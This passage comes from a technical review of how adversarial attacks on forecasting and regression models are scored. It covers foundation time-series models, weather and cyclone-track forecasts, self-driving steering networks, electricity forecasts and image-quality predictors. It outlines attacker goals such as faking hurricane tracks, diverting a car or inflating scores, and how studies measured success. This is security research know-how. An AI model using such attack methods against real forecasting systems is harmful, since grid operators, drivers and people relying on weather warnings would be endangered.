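| Halved the distance to the target | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Doubled the error | 1 | 0.37 |
| Hit the target exactly | 1 | 0.00 |
| Multiplied the error by ten | 9 | 0.0001 |
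| Cut the distance to a tenth | 0.9 | 0.0001 |

A RED of 1 can mean a moderate loss of accuracy or complete control over the forecast. An average of targeted and untargeted REDs would mostly reflect the untargeted ones. The PRS and the DRS are more comparable, since doubling one distance and halving the other both give 0.37.

Even within one kind of attack, averages of RED and of the exponential scores can rank models differently. Suppose an untargeted attack on one model leaves the first of two forecasts alone and multiplies the error of the second by nine, while on another model it triples the error of both. The first model looks less robust by mean RED (4 against 2) but more robust by mean PRS (0.50 against 0.14). One ruined forecast can dominate the mean RED. The PRS is nearly the same for a fivefold error as for a ninefold one, so its mean behaves more like a count of spoiled forecasts.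 Mean RED would probably matter more to a grid operator who pays for every megawatt of error, and mean PRS to one who needs to know how often the forecast is usable.

Targeted averages have the reverse problem, because the RED of an attack that backfires can be arbitrarily negative. If six attacks hit their targets exactly and a seventh multiplies the distance to its target by seven, the mean RED is 0, the same as if none of the attacks had any effect. Their mean DRS is 0.14.

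### Six foundation models under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS as their developers released them. The eight datasets cover road traffic, cloud computing, electricity consumption, electrical transformers, sales, weather, solar power and births in the United States. In the main tests, each model received 128 past time steps. They measured error by the normalised mean absolute error (NMAE), the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values.

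Four of the models were attacked with PGD, using 300 steps. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert their inputs into discrete values, which makes standard gradient attacks impractical, so they were attacked only with black-box methods, mainly SimBA. SimBA tries directions in random order and keeps a change if it helps the attacker. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average untargeted RED among the eight datasets.

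| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM did worst under PGD by a wide margin. Its RED of 48.79 on the solar data means that its error grew to about 50 times the clean value. TimeMoE, unusually, withstood the gradient attack better than the query attack.

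Each figure averages over 16 budgets. The attacker could change between a quarter and all of the time steps, each by at most 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series. For a series with a variance of 1, the largest budget lets the attacker shift every input by one standard deviation, more than six times the limit in the wind study. The averages are therefore a poor guide to the effect of small perturbations. Scaling by the variance also makes the budget depend on the unit, unless the tester standardises the series first. If wind power has a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, its variance is 100 and the smallest limit is 25 megawatts. In gigawatts, the variance of the same data is 0.0001, and the limit shrinks to 0.025 megawatts. Scaling by the standard deviation would avoid this.

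Zhang and colleagues warn that RED can exaggerate an attack's effect when the clean error is very low, so they plot robustness curves, which show the absolute error at each budget. On US births, for example, TimesFM had a clean NMAE of 0.02 and TabPFN-TS one of 0.10. Under SimBA, TimesFM had the higher RED, 3.16 against 2.50, so it looks less robust. But those REDs correspond to attacked errors of roughly 0.08 for TimesFM and 0.35 for TabPFN-TS, so TimesFM's forecasts were still about four times as accurate.

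TimesFM's collapse under PGD can't be explained this way. On the solar data, its clean error was 0.36, close to the other three models' 0.41 or 0.42, yet none of those had a RED above 1.05 under the same attack. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from accidental faults. It tested 21 forecasting models on inputs with simulated faults, such as a sensor failure that spreads to other readings. Foundation models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile. The model with the second-lowest clean error became the worst under faults, which a small denominator alone can't cause.

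The clean error complicates other comparisons in the foundation model study. PGD tended to degrade larger models' forecasts more, but the TimesFM version with 500 million parameters looked more robust than the one with 200 million. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the larger version's weak clean forecasts. Long-range forecasts also had lower REDs than short-range ones for most models, possibly because they were less accurate to begin with. The study avoided this problem when comparing input history lengths by reporting plain errors. A longer history made clean forecasts more accurate, but when PGD could alter half of the time steps, extending the history from 128 to 512 steps raised the error more than sevenfold.

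In a December 2025 revision, Zhang and colleagues added that perturbations made for one foundation model work poorly on others, and that fine-tuning on attacked inputs makes models substantially more robust, even with data from other domains.

### Targets made by rule

The targets that Zhang and colleagues derived from the clean forecast all follow one formula:

$$y_{adv,\tau}=a\,\hat{y}_\tau+c(\tau)$$

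The subscript τ is the forecast step. A positive a scales the forecast and a negative a flips it. The shift c(τ) is bτ for a steady drift, and for a local offset it is zero except at selected steps.

Scaling the clean wind forecast (54, 46) by a = 0.5 gives (27, 23), while adding a drift of 2 megawatts per hour to the clean forecast gives (56, 50). Flipping the forecast with a = −1 gives (−54, −46), which is impossible for wind power. But if the tester first subtracts the mean of 50, flipping turns (4, −4) into (−4, 4), and adding the mean back gives (46, 54), which is what the trader wanted. The rule can therefore produce a realistic target that nobody specified in advance, but only if the tester chooses a suitable baseline.

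The table shows the mean targeted RED under PGD over all datasets and budgets. The last two columns are local offsets.

| Model | Flip (a = −1) | Halve (a = 0.5) | Double (a = 2) | Drift (b = 0.1) | Last half only | Last quarter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| TimeMoE | 0.23 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.12 | −1.54 | −3.76 |
| UniTS | 0.45 | −0.76 | −0.01 | 0.09 | −2.61 | −6.16 |
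| Moirai | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

On average, attacks on TimesFM moved its forecast 80% of the way to a drifting target. Changing the whole forecast was generally easier than changing one part of it, and changing only a quarter was harder than changing only half. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models lack strong constraints on a forecast's overall shape, but that their smoothing over neighbouring steps makes it hard to change one stretch without affecting the rest.

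That may be right, but RED's denominator exaggerates the contrast. In an eight-hour forecast, a target that raises only the last two hours, by 10 megawatts each, has a mean absolute distance of 2.5 megawatts from the clean forecast. An attack that raises all eight hours by 5 megawatts leaves every hour 5 megawatts from the target, so the RED is −1. If the target were 10 megawatts higher in all eight hours, the same attack would cover half the distance and have a RED of 0.5. A local target starts close to the clean forecast, which makes the denominator small, so any disturbance outside the chosen hours counts heavily.

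The global targets differ in the same way. The halved target starts at a distance of half the forecast's size and the flipped target at twice its size, so the same movement changes RED four times as much for the halved target. This may partly explain why UniTS has a RED of −0.76 for one and 0.45 for the other.

The large negative values are also weak evidence of robustness. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, which gives a RED of 0, so a negative value means the search ended with an input that was worse for the attacker than the original. An attacker who kept the best input found during the search would never score below 0. The negative values under SimBA are puzzling because SimBA accepts only changes that improve the attack objective, yet UniTS still had a RED of −5.07 for the last quarter. The objective and the score probably differed in some respect, such as the error measure.

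### When a larger budget stops helping

Untargeted attacks did more damage as the budget grew. Targeted attacks brought the forecast closer to the target only up to a certain budget. Increasing the budget further did not help and sometimes left the forecast farther from the target, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to oversteering.

Some levelling off is inevitable, because a forecast that has reached its target cannot get any closer. But a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the best possible targeted attack can never get worse as the budget grows. If the measured RED falls, the search method has failed to find perturbations as good as those it found with a smaller budget.

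The toy model can reproduce this. The clean prediction is 0.60, the target is 0.50, and each PGD step changes both inputs by 0.05, which moves the prediction by 0.035. With a budget of 0.14, the first two steps lower the prediction to 0.53. Clipping shortens the third step, which ends at 0.502, and the attack stays there with a RED of 0.98. With a budget of 0.20, the full third step fits within the budget, so the prediction overshoots the target to 0.495. The fourth step returns it to 0.53, and the prediction then alternates between those two values. If the attack stops after an even number of steps, the RED is only 0.70, so a larger budget can give the attacker a worse result on the same model. Smaller steps, or keeping the best input found, would largely remove the effect.

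### Reporting the distance itself

*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports targeted success without a ratio. It adapts the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack from image classification to forecasting. The adapted attack optimises the altered input directly, minimising the size of the change plus the squared distance between the forecast and the target. Fre-CW adds a second loss that compares frequency spectra, so that the altered input keeps the original's periodic patterns and the forecast takes on the target's. The paper tests the attack on six datasets against a transformer (PatchTST) and a linear model (DLinear).

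They list the MAE and mean squared error (MSE) between the forecast and the target. Because they also give both distances without an attack, a reader can compute RED. For PatchTST on the weather data:

| Attack | MAE to target | RED from MAE | MSE to target | RED from MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.216 | – | 0.169 | – |
| FGSM | 0.196 | 0.09 | 0.130 | 0.23 |
| PGD | 0.125 | 0.42 | 0.111 | 0.34 |
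| C&W | 0.093 | 0.57 | 0.082 | 0.51 |
| Fre-CW | 0.086 | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.53 |

The final distance alone is enough to compare attacks on one model and dataset, but not to compare datasets. Against PatchTST, Fre-CW covered a larger share of the distance to the target on the transformer dataset ETTm1 (RED 0.45) than on the electricity data (RED 0.38). It still ended closer to the target on the electricity data (0.154, against 0.198 on ETTm1), where the clean forecasts were already closer.

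The choice of target makes even the RED hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues set the target to the true future series plus 10% of its absolute size. An attacker would need to know the future to use this target, and most of the starting distance is the model's own forecasting error. On ETTh1, another electricity-transformer dataset, PatchTST's clean forecast has an MAE of 0.405 to the truth and 0.420 to the target. A perfectly successful attack would make the forecast much more accurate, reducing its error to a tenth of the true values' average size, or roughly 0.1 or less on standardised data. The DRS would be 0 and the PRS would be 1. Targets built from the clean forecast avoid this problem, because the starting distance is then the change that the attacker wants.

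Feng and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on two of the datasets. On ETTh1, PGD raised PatchTST's MAE from 0.405 to 0.531, compared with 0.498 for Fre-CW, although they conclude that C&W and Fre-CW beat the older methods. On ETTh2, Fre-CW was the strongest attack, with an untargeted RED of 0.64. Its targeted RED there was 0.30, which makes the untargeted attack look more than twice as effective. The gap is much smaller when both results are expressed as factors, since the error grew by a factor of 1.64 and the distance to the target shrank by a factor of 1.43.

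## How is an attack measured when only certain outputs or a later decision matter?

The scores so far weigh every hour or place in a forecast equally, but an attacker may want to change only a few of them. *FABLE*, the 2025 attack on weather models, gives the example of someone who would profit from a false forecast of heavy rain over a major farming region. Such an attacker has no reason to alter the forecast elsewhere. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real case in which French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at a Paris airport, after unusual spikes there coincided with profitable bets on the weather.

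### How an overall score misses a local attack

Suppose a model forecasts the temperature at 100 locations. An attacker wants to raise the forecasts for 4 of them by 10 degrees and leave the other 96 unchanged. The attack raises the 4 forecasts by exactly 10 degrees, but it also moves each of the other 96 by 2 degrees.

| Locations | RMSE to target, clean | RMSE to target, attacked | DRS |
|---|---|---|---|
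| All 100 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| The 4 targeted | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The other 96 | 0.00 | 2.00 | – |

The overall distance starts at √(4 × 10²/100) = 2.00 and ends at √(96 × 2²/100) = 1.96. The DRS, which measures movement toward the target, is therefore 0.98, and the model looks almost perfectly robust even though the attacker fully controls the four forecasts he cares about. With the mean absolute error, the distance grows from 0.40 to 1.92, so the attack appears to have moved the forecasts away from the target.

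A smaller side effect can hide a successful attack on a larger map. If the attacker wants to shift k of n forecasts by s, the overall RMSE stays the same when the other forecasts each move by s√(k/(n − k)). For a 10-degree shift, that is about 2 degrees when the attacker targets 4 locations out of 100, but only 0.2 degrees for 4 out of 10,000.

A score computed only on the four targeted locations correctly measures the attacker's control. But it would still be 0 if the other 96 forecasts had moved by 20 degrees, a change that forecasters would probably notice and that would mislead many more people. The tester therefore needs a second number for the rest of the map.

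### Errors inside and outside the region

*FABLE* uses such a pair. If S is the set of places and times whose forecasts the attacker wants to change, the two errors are

$$\text{In-AE}=\sum_{i\in S}|\hat y_{adv,i}-y_{adv,i}|\qquad\qquad \text{Out-AE}=\sum_{i\notin S}|\hat y_{adv,i}-y_{adv,i}|$$

Outside S, the target is the clean forecast. Out-AE therefore measures instability, or how far the attack moved the forecast where it was supposed to leave it unchanged. In the example with 100 locations, In-AE falls from 40 to 0 and Out-AE rises from 0 to 192.

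Three further measures describe the altered input. "Closeness" is the absolute difference between the original and altered inputs, so a lower value means they are closer. The other two measure whether the input still looks like weather, where temperatures are usually similar in neighbouring places and on consecutive days. R_S is the average change in Moran's I, a statistic that rises when nearby places have similar values. R_T is the average change in autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles itself some steps later.

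Closeness alone doesn't show whether an alteration is plausible. For example, one attack might change daily temperatures of 11, 12, 13 and 14 degrees to 12, 13, 14 and 15, and another might change them to 12, 11, 14 and 13. Both change every value by 1 degree, so the altered series are equally close to the original. But the first attack keeps the steady warming and the day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.25, while the second turns the warming into a zigzag and lowers the autocorrelation to −0.15.

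To preserve these patterns, the FABLE attack splits the input into smooth, large-scale components and fine local detail, and mostly changes the detail. The paper compares FABLE with random noise, the single-step FGSM, the wind study's targeted PGD, ALA and STPGD. The paper adapted the last two, which are earlier attacks on renewable energy and traffic forecasts, to aim at a target.

The table shows two of the four tests. In the North American test, the model forecasts temperature for 12 days at 1,320 locations, and each attack tries to raise or lower the forecast for one large city by 9 to 10 kelvins on the peak day and by less on the days around it. The global test attacks FourCastNet, and the target covers a random grid cell and its eight neighbours. All values in the table are in standardised units.

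| Attack | North America: In-AE | Out-AE | Closeness | Global: In-AE | Out-AE | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.37 | 1.31 | 0.014 | 3.05 | 21.59 | 0.009 |
| ALA | 0.36 | 2.40 | 0.015 | 0.63 | 14.46 | 0.021 |
| Wind study's PGD | 0.41 | 9.75 | 0.035 | 0.69 | 36.60 | 0.021 |
| STPGD | 0.42 | 8.08 | 0.027 | 6.09 | 52.35 | 0.023 |
| FGSM | 0.75 | 1,496.28 | 0.100 | 21.25 | 3,003.44 | 0.100 |
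| Random noise | 2.22 | 287.92 | 0.062 | 37.62 | 6,237.18 | 0.171 |

In North America, the first four attacks came about equally close to their targets, but the wind study's PGD disturbed the rest of the map more than seven times as much as FABLE did. An overall score would have been misleading here too. Before the attack, the forecast differed from its target by at most 10 kelvins on each of 12 days, or about 3.1 standardised units in total. After the PGD attack, the errors in the target city and on the rest of the map add up to 10.2. By total absolute distance, the attack moved the forecast away from its target, although it nearly matched the best methods in the city it was aimed at.

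The global test is less favourable to FABLE. The paper says FABLE consistently has the smaller Out-AE, but in this test ALA did better both inside and outside the target region. FABLE had the advantage of changing the input less than half as much as ALA.

The paper also ranks the attacks by how often each came first across four datasets and five measures. FABLE came first in 11 of the 20 comparisons and ALA in 5, but FABLE never came first on In-AE. Because three of the five measures concern the input, this ranking favours an inconspicuous attack over one that reaches its target.

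An attack that does nothing has a perfect Out-AE and perfect closeness, and FABLE's result in the rainfall test comes near this. Its Out-AE was 61, against 147 for ALA, but its In-AE of 69.4 was no better than the 69.0 for random noise. A low Out-AE is impressive only if the attack also made clear progress inside the region, and the paper doesn't report the In-AE of the clean forecasts, which readers would need to calculate that progress.

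The results also depend on a setting that controls how strongly FABLE avoids visible changes. In a separate test on North American temperatures, raising this setting tenfold cut the closeness value from 0.0135 to 0.0025, while In-AE rose only from 0.39 to 0.46. A fairer comparison would show every attack at several settings.

Better closeness also does not guarantee that an attack goes undetected. In the global temperature test, an isolation forest, one of three anomaly detectors, flagged 95% of FABLE's altered inputs and 97% of ALA's, so FABLE's smaller changes gave it almost no advantage against this detector. However, about a third of the detector's alarms were for clean inputs.

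Region-based errors suit a local attack much better than an overall score does, but they are harder to compare between studies. In-AE is a sum, so it grows with the size of the region. FABLE's In-AE was about eight times as high in the global test as in North America, but the global test covered nine grid cells instead of one. The values per cell are nearly equal (0.34 globally and 0.37 in North America). Averaging over the cells would remove the effect of region size, and dividing by the clean distance would turn In-AE into a regional RED.

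It also matters whether the target or the perturbation is local. FABLE's attacker may alter the input anywhere to change the forecast in one place. Arif and colleagues allowed changes only within a patch over South America. The temperature forecast there changed but didn't resemble the target, possibly because the model mixes information from neighbouring areas. They judged this from maps of the differences, but an error calculated for the region would have measured how far the forecast was from the target.

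### When does a wrong steering angle count?

A regional error is still a distance between numbers, and sometimes those numbers matter only because of what a person or machine does with them. A self-driving car can tolerate many small steering errors, but a large one can take it off the road. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) therefore counted an attack as successful only if it moved the predicted steering angle by more than 0.3. They tested three neural networks that predict the angle from a camera image, on a scale from −1 to 1. They chose 0.3 partly because a track drawn with that deviation clearly turned the wrong way.

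The choice matters a great deal. For one road image, the clean prediction was −0.04, and the five attacks produced these results:

| Attack | Attacked prediction | Deviation | Success at 0.3 | Success at 0.4 | Success at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, targeted FGSM | 0.03 | 0.07 | no | no | no |
| Optimisation for each image | 0.27 | 0.31 | yes | no | no |
| Generator network | 0.36 | 0.41 | yes | yes | no |
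| Generator network, one change for all images | 0.47 | 0.51 | yes | yes | yes |
| Optimisation, one change for all images | 0.67 | 0.72 | yes | yes | yes |

On this image, four of the five attacks succeed at a threshold of 0.3 but only two at 0.5. Over the whole test, the success rates of all five attacks began to fall when the threshold reached 0.3. This may reflect the design of the attacks as much as the robustness of the networks. The optimisation attack, for example, searches for a small change to the image that moves the prediction by 0.3, and nothing in that aim favours moving it much further. If the attack still aimed for 0.3 as the threshold rose, its success rate was bound to drop.

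At 0.3, the iterative FGSM succeeded on 16% to 59% of the images, depending on the network, while every other attack succeeded on at least 91%. Rates this high make it hard to compare models or defences. Deng, Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly lowered the success rates of the four stronger attacks, but it may still have reduced the deviations.

In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) divided the squared error under attack by the clean squared error instead of using a threshold. Over 100 images, the median ratio was 2.43 and the maximum was 69. It is hard to tell from these ratios where the car would go. In one example, the attack changed the predicted angle from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, and the clean prediction was off by about 1 degree. If the change led directly away from the true angle, the error grew from about 1 to about 3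 degrees, and the squared error grew about ninefold. Whether a two-degree change takes a car out of its lane depends on how long it lasts.

### From the angle to the path

A car steers many times a second, and its errors can accumulate or cancel out. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on the road in a driving simulator and looked for the patterns that caused the most trouble. To guide the search, they tried three measures of the attack's effect over the frames in which the lines were visible:

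$$\sum_t \theta_t \qquad\qquad \sum_t |\theta_t-\theta_t^{0}| \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\sum_t \lVert p_t-p_t^{0}\rVert^2}$$

Here θ_t is the steering angle in frame t, with positive values to the right, and p_t is the car's position. The superscript 0 marks a run without painted lines. The signed sum keeps the direction, so an attacker can maximise it to send the car right or minimise it to send the car left. The absolute difference and the path deviation grow equally whichever side the car leaves the road.

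A toy model of a car on a straight road shows what each measure captures. In every frame, the steering angle changes the car's heading slightly, and the car then moves sideways according to its heading. Without the attack, the steering angle is 0 throughout.

| Steering in four frames | Signed sum | Absolute difference | Path deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.62 |
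| −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 3.62 |
| 0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.94 |
| 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.95 |

In the third row, the car swerves right and then straightens out, possibly already in another lane, but the signed sum is 0. The absolute difference is above 0, but it is the same for the harmless wobble in the last row. Only the path deviation differs between the two rows, and it doesn't show whether the car moved right or left.

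In the simulator, Boloor and colleagues ran 600 trials with each measure in each of three situations. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the car stayed safe, so a low number means the search found dangerous patterns using that measure.

| Measure | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 18.2 | 99.0 | 72.2 |
| Absolute difference | 0.2 | 22.7 | 0.0 |
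| Path deviation | 64.6 | 23.8 | 57.2 |

The signed sum of the steering angles was almost useless on the straight road because the network had learned to recover from a wrong position. After a swerve it steered back, and the angles cancelled out. The absolute difference worked best everywhere, and it led to collisions in 95.2% of the right-turn trials.

Path deviation is closer to the physical harm, so its weaker results are surprising. One reason may be that it compares positions frame by frame, so a car that follows the correct route too fast counts as deviating because it is ahead of its normal position. Boloor and colleagues saw one successful attack in a left turn that also changed the throttle and sped the car up. The best measure for finding attacks may not be the best for reporting their harm. Collisions and lane violations are easier to interpret as measures of harm than any of the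 three.

Whether a crash counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. Boloor and colleagues also tried to hijack the car by making it go a different way at an intersection without breaking any traffic rules. By this definition, an attack that causes a crash has failed. Attacks that tried to make the car go straight instead of right succeeded in 25.9% of attempts, but those that tried to make it turn left instead of going straight never succeeded.

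Measures based on the car's path describe danger better than steering-angle error does, but they depend on the car's speed, the road and how the car recovers, as well as the network. A tester can use them to compare two networks on the same simulated routes, but can't directly compare numbers from different simulators.

### Detected and false cyclone tracks

Weather forecasts often feed into other programs. Deng, Santos and colleagues attacked GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, together with TempestExtremes, a program that finds tropical cyclones in a forecast and links them into tracks. An attacker might want the forecast to show a hurricane heading for a region full of oil refineries. He can specify the false track without knowing which winds and pressures would produce it.

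The location measure of success is the share of the target track's grid cells in which the program reported a cyclone at any time. The track measure compares target and predicted positions at each time step. A target track counts as detected if at least half of its positions match the nearest predicted track to within 1 or 2 degrees, depending on the dataset. A predicted track is a false alarm if it matches no target track, or matches one only at the start and then diverges.

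The table shows results for ten major cyclones and 9.5-day forecasts. In these tests, the attacks altered GraphCast's finished forecast before it reached the tracking program. Cyc-Attack is the paper's own method.

| Attack | Target cells hit | Target tracks detected | False tracks among those predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack | 56% | 75% | 8% |
| Method from *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* | 29% | 10% | 70% |
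| ALA | 26% | 22% | 59% |
| Wind study's PGD | 22% | 2% | 88% |

The three older attacks hit a similar share of the target cells but produced very different numbers of complete tracks. ALA hit slightly fewer cells than the method above it but produced more of the desired tracks, although with only ten storms that difference is very uncertain. The low detection rate of the wind study's PGD is clearer evidence that an attack can hit scattered target cells without producing a track.

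The usual false positive rate, the share of cells without a cyclone in which the program wrongly reports one, is of little help because cyclones are so rare. For the wind study's PGD attack, the rate was only 0.45%, but the map has 64,800 cells, so the program wrongly reported a cyclone in about 290 cells per storm.

An attack on GraphCast itself has to work through the model's input, which is harder. It can change only two time steps, and the model then computes 38 steps from them. Cyc-Attack still produced 65% of the target tracks in this setting, while ALA produced 4%. Hurricane Zeta of 2020 shows how success depended on the distance between the false track and the original forecast:

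| Mean distance from original track | Target cells hit | Target track detected |
|---|---|---|
| 755 km | 0% | no |
| 480 km | 40% | no |
| 240 km | 40% | yes |
| 180 km | 50% | yes |

The targets at 480 and 240 km have the same location score, but only the nearer one was detected by the track measure. The predicted track stayed close enough to the nearer target throughout but followed only the beginning of the farther one. A track can be detected with only 40% of its cells hit because the track measure, unlike the location measure, counts near misses.

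The result for the farthest target is the most worrying. The original hurricane vanished from the forecast, so anyone in its path would have received no warning, yet both measures are 0, which would normally mean that the attack had failed. A measure of progress toward the false track can't detect that the real one has disappeared. Deng, Santos and colleagues tested removal as a separate goal, and the attack succeeded for Zeta. A tester should therefore also report how often the real track disappears.

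Track measures are closer to what an emergency planner would use than errors in pressure or wind, but they depend on the tracking program, the permitted distance and the rule that half of the positions must match. A different tracking program could give the same altered forecast a different score. Results for two weather models are comparable only if the tester uses the same program, distance and matching rule for both.

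### What a biased forecast costs

For electricity demand, the consequences have a price. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who doesn't know the forecasting model's parameters and can change only the temperatures that it receives from online weather services. The attacker wants to push the demand forecast as far as possible in one direction, up or down:

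$$\min_{\tilde x}\;\gamma f_\theta(\tilde x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \tilde x-x\rVert\le\epsilon$$

The attack lowers the forecast when γ = 1 and raises it when γ = −1. The direction is part of the attacker's goal. For example, an attacker may only want a product's quality score to rise.

Chen and colleagues then simulated how a grid operator would schedule power plants from the altered forecasts. Changes of a few degrees in the temperature data could raise operating costs, produce schedules that the plants couldn't carry out, and even lead to load shedding, in which the operator cuts off some customers because power is short.

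The cost of a forecast error depends on its direction. Suppose the true demand for one hour is 1,000 megawatts. Power scheduled in advance costs $40 per megawatt-hour, and power bought at the last minute costs $200. With a perfect forecast, the bill is $40,000.

| Forecast (megawatts) | Error | Scheduled in advance | Bought at the last minute | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 50 | $42,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
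| 950 | 50 | $38,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

The two forecasts have the same error, and therefore the same PRS, but the low forecast adds four times as much cost. If the operator can get only 40 megawatts at short notice, a forecast of 960 would only add cost, but a forecast of 950 would leave customers without 10 megawatts of power.

*Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) makes the same point about forecasting in general, that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. It adds that no simple formula converts forecast errors into costs, because of the physical limits of a power system. Operators in California may adjust demand forecasts on purpose, for example to have more capacity available that can change its output quickly. A tester would misjudge these adjustments by counting every departure from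 the most accurate forecast as harm.

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* traces how attacks on an electricity price forecast affect the production schedule a factory computes from it, and examines how the damage varies with the season and the factory's flexibility. Forecast error is a poor measure of that damage. For example, a factory can run in either of two hours and chooses the one with the lower forecast price. The true prices are $50 and $60 per megawatt-hour.

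| Forecast prices | RMSE | Hour chosen | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: $52, $58 | 2.0 | first | $50 |
| Attack D: $72, $78 | 20.1 | first | $50 |
| Attack E: $56, $54 | 6.0 | second | $60 |

Attack D multiplies the error by ten but does no damage, because the first hour still looks cheaper. Attack E increases the error much less but makes the factory pay 20% more. Attack D would be far worse by the PRS (0.0001, against 0.14 for attack E).

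Cost measures the harm to this factory well, but it depends on who uses the forecast as well as on the forecasting model. A factory that has to run in both hours would pay the same in all three cases, so even attack E would cost it nothing extra. A grid operator with plenty of spare capacity would lose less from a demand forecast that is too low than one with almost none. A tester can still compare two models fairly by cost if both are run through the same simulated power system at the same prices.

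## How is the inflation of a predicted score measured?

Some models output a rating or a valuation, and someone profits if it is higher. A homeowner wants a high estimate for a house, and a company that enters its image-processing software in a competition wants high scores for its pictures. Like an attacker who wants to push up a demand forecast, they want a higher output but have no exact value in mind.

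The best-studied case is image-quality predictors, neural networks that estimate the average rating people would give a picture. A no-reference predictor takes only the picture as input, while a full-reference predictor compares it with an undamaged original. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics to Adversarial Attacks* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) lists several people who could profit from inflated scores. For example, Bing has used image quality to rank search results, and developers can climb a leaderboard by exploiting a predictor's weaknesses instead of improving their pictures.

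Usually nobody has rated the altered picture, so a tester has no true value to compare the attacked prediction with. Most testers compare it with the prediction for the original picture instead and count any rise as inflation. That is reasonable if the alteration is invisible. If it visibly damages the picture, the rise understates the inflation. Suppose a picture's predicted score is 0.5 before and after an attack, but people's rating of it falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The predicted score hasn't risen, yet it is now 0.2 too high. Antsiferova and colleagues estimated the damage with simple formulas rather than by studying how people perceive the altered pictures. One such formula is SSIM (structural similarity), which equals 1 if the altered picture is identical to the original.

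### Five measures of a rise

Antsiferova and colleagues use five measures that, unlike a success rate, need no threshold. In the formulas, f(xᵢ) is the clean score of picture i and f(x′ᵢ) is its score after the attack. The clean scores run from 0 to 1.

Absolute gain is the average change. Relative gain divides each change by the clean score plus 1:

$$\text{Abs. gain}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x'_i)-f(x_i)\big)\qquad\quad \text{Rel. gain}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{f(x'_i)-f(x_i)}{f(x_i)+1}$$

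The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also means that relative gain adjusts little for the original score. The denominator lies between 1 and 2, so each picture's relative gain is between half of its absolute gain and all of it. For example, a score that doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 has a relative gain of only 0.09.

The logarithmic robustness score compares an allowable change with the actual one:

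$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log_{10}\frac{\max\{1-f(x'_i),\,f(x_i)\}}{|f(x'_i)-f(x_i)|}$$

Here a higher value means a more robust predictor. An R of 1 for a picture means its score moved by a tenth of the allowable change. The denominator is an absolute value, so a fall in the score counts the same as a rise.

The last two measures compare the whole collection of scores before and after the attack. Let F(s) be the share of pictures with a clean score of at most s, and G(s) the same share after the attack. The Wasserstein and energy distance scores are

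$$W=\pm\int|F(s)-G(s)|\,ds\qquad\quad E=\pm\sqrt{2\int\big(F(s)-G(s)\big)^2ds}$$

with a plus sign if the average score rose and a minus sign if it fell.

Suppose three pictures have clean scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows three possible results of an attack.

| Result | Attacked scores | Abs. gain | Rel. gain | W | E | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even rise | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
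| One large rise | 0.90, 0.41, 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Reversal | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | ∞ |

The single large rise is worse than the even one by the first four measures, but the predictor with the single large rise looks far more robust by R. Its two nearly unchanged pictures each contribute about 1.8 to the average, which outweighs the −0.54 from the picture whose score jumped. R is infinite if any picture's score does not change.

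In the reversal, the worst and best pictures swap scores. The collection of scores is unchanged, so the Wasserstein and energy scores are both 0. The absolute gain is also 0, because the rise in one picture's score cancels the fall in the other's.

Names and formulas also vary between studies. In *Beyond Score Changes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) average the absolute values of the score changes and call the result "absolute gain". By that measure, the reversal would have a gain of 0.27 instead of 0. Their version of R uses the clean score in both terms of the numerator. For a picture whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, that version gives 0.12, while the formula above gives −0.48.

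### Fifteen predictors, nine attacks

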